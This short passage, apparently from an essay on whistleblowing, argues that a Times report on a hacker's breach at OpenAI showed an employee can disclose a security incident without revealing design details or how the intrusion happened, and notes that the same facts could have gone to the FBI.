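The Times story shows that an employee can reveal a breach without revealing the secrets. It included no design details and did not explain how the hacker got in. By then OpenAI had fixed the flaw, so the story gave other hackers little help. Publishing it in April 2023 would have been riskier, but an employee could have told the FBI the same facts that month.
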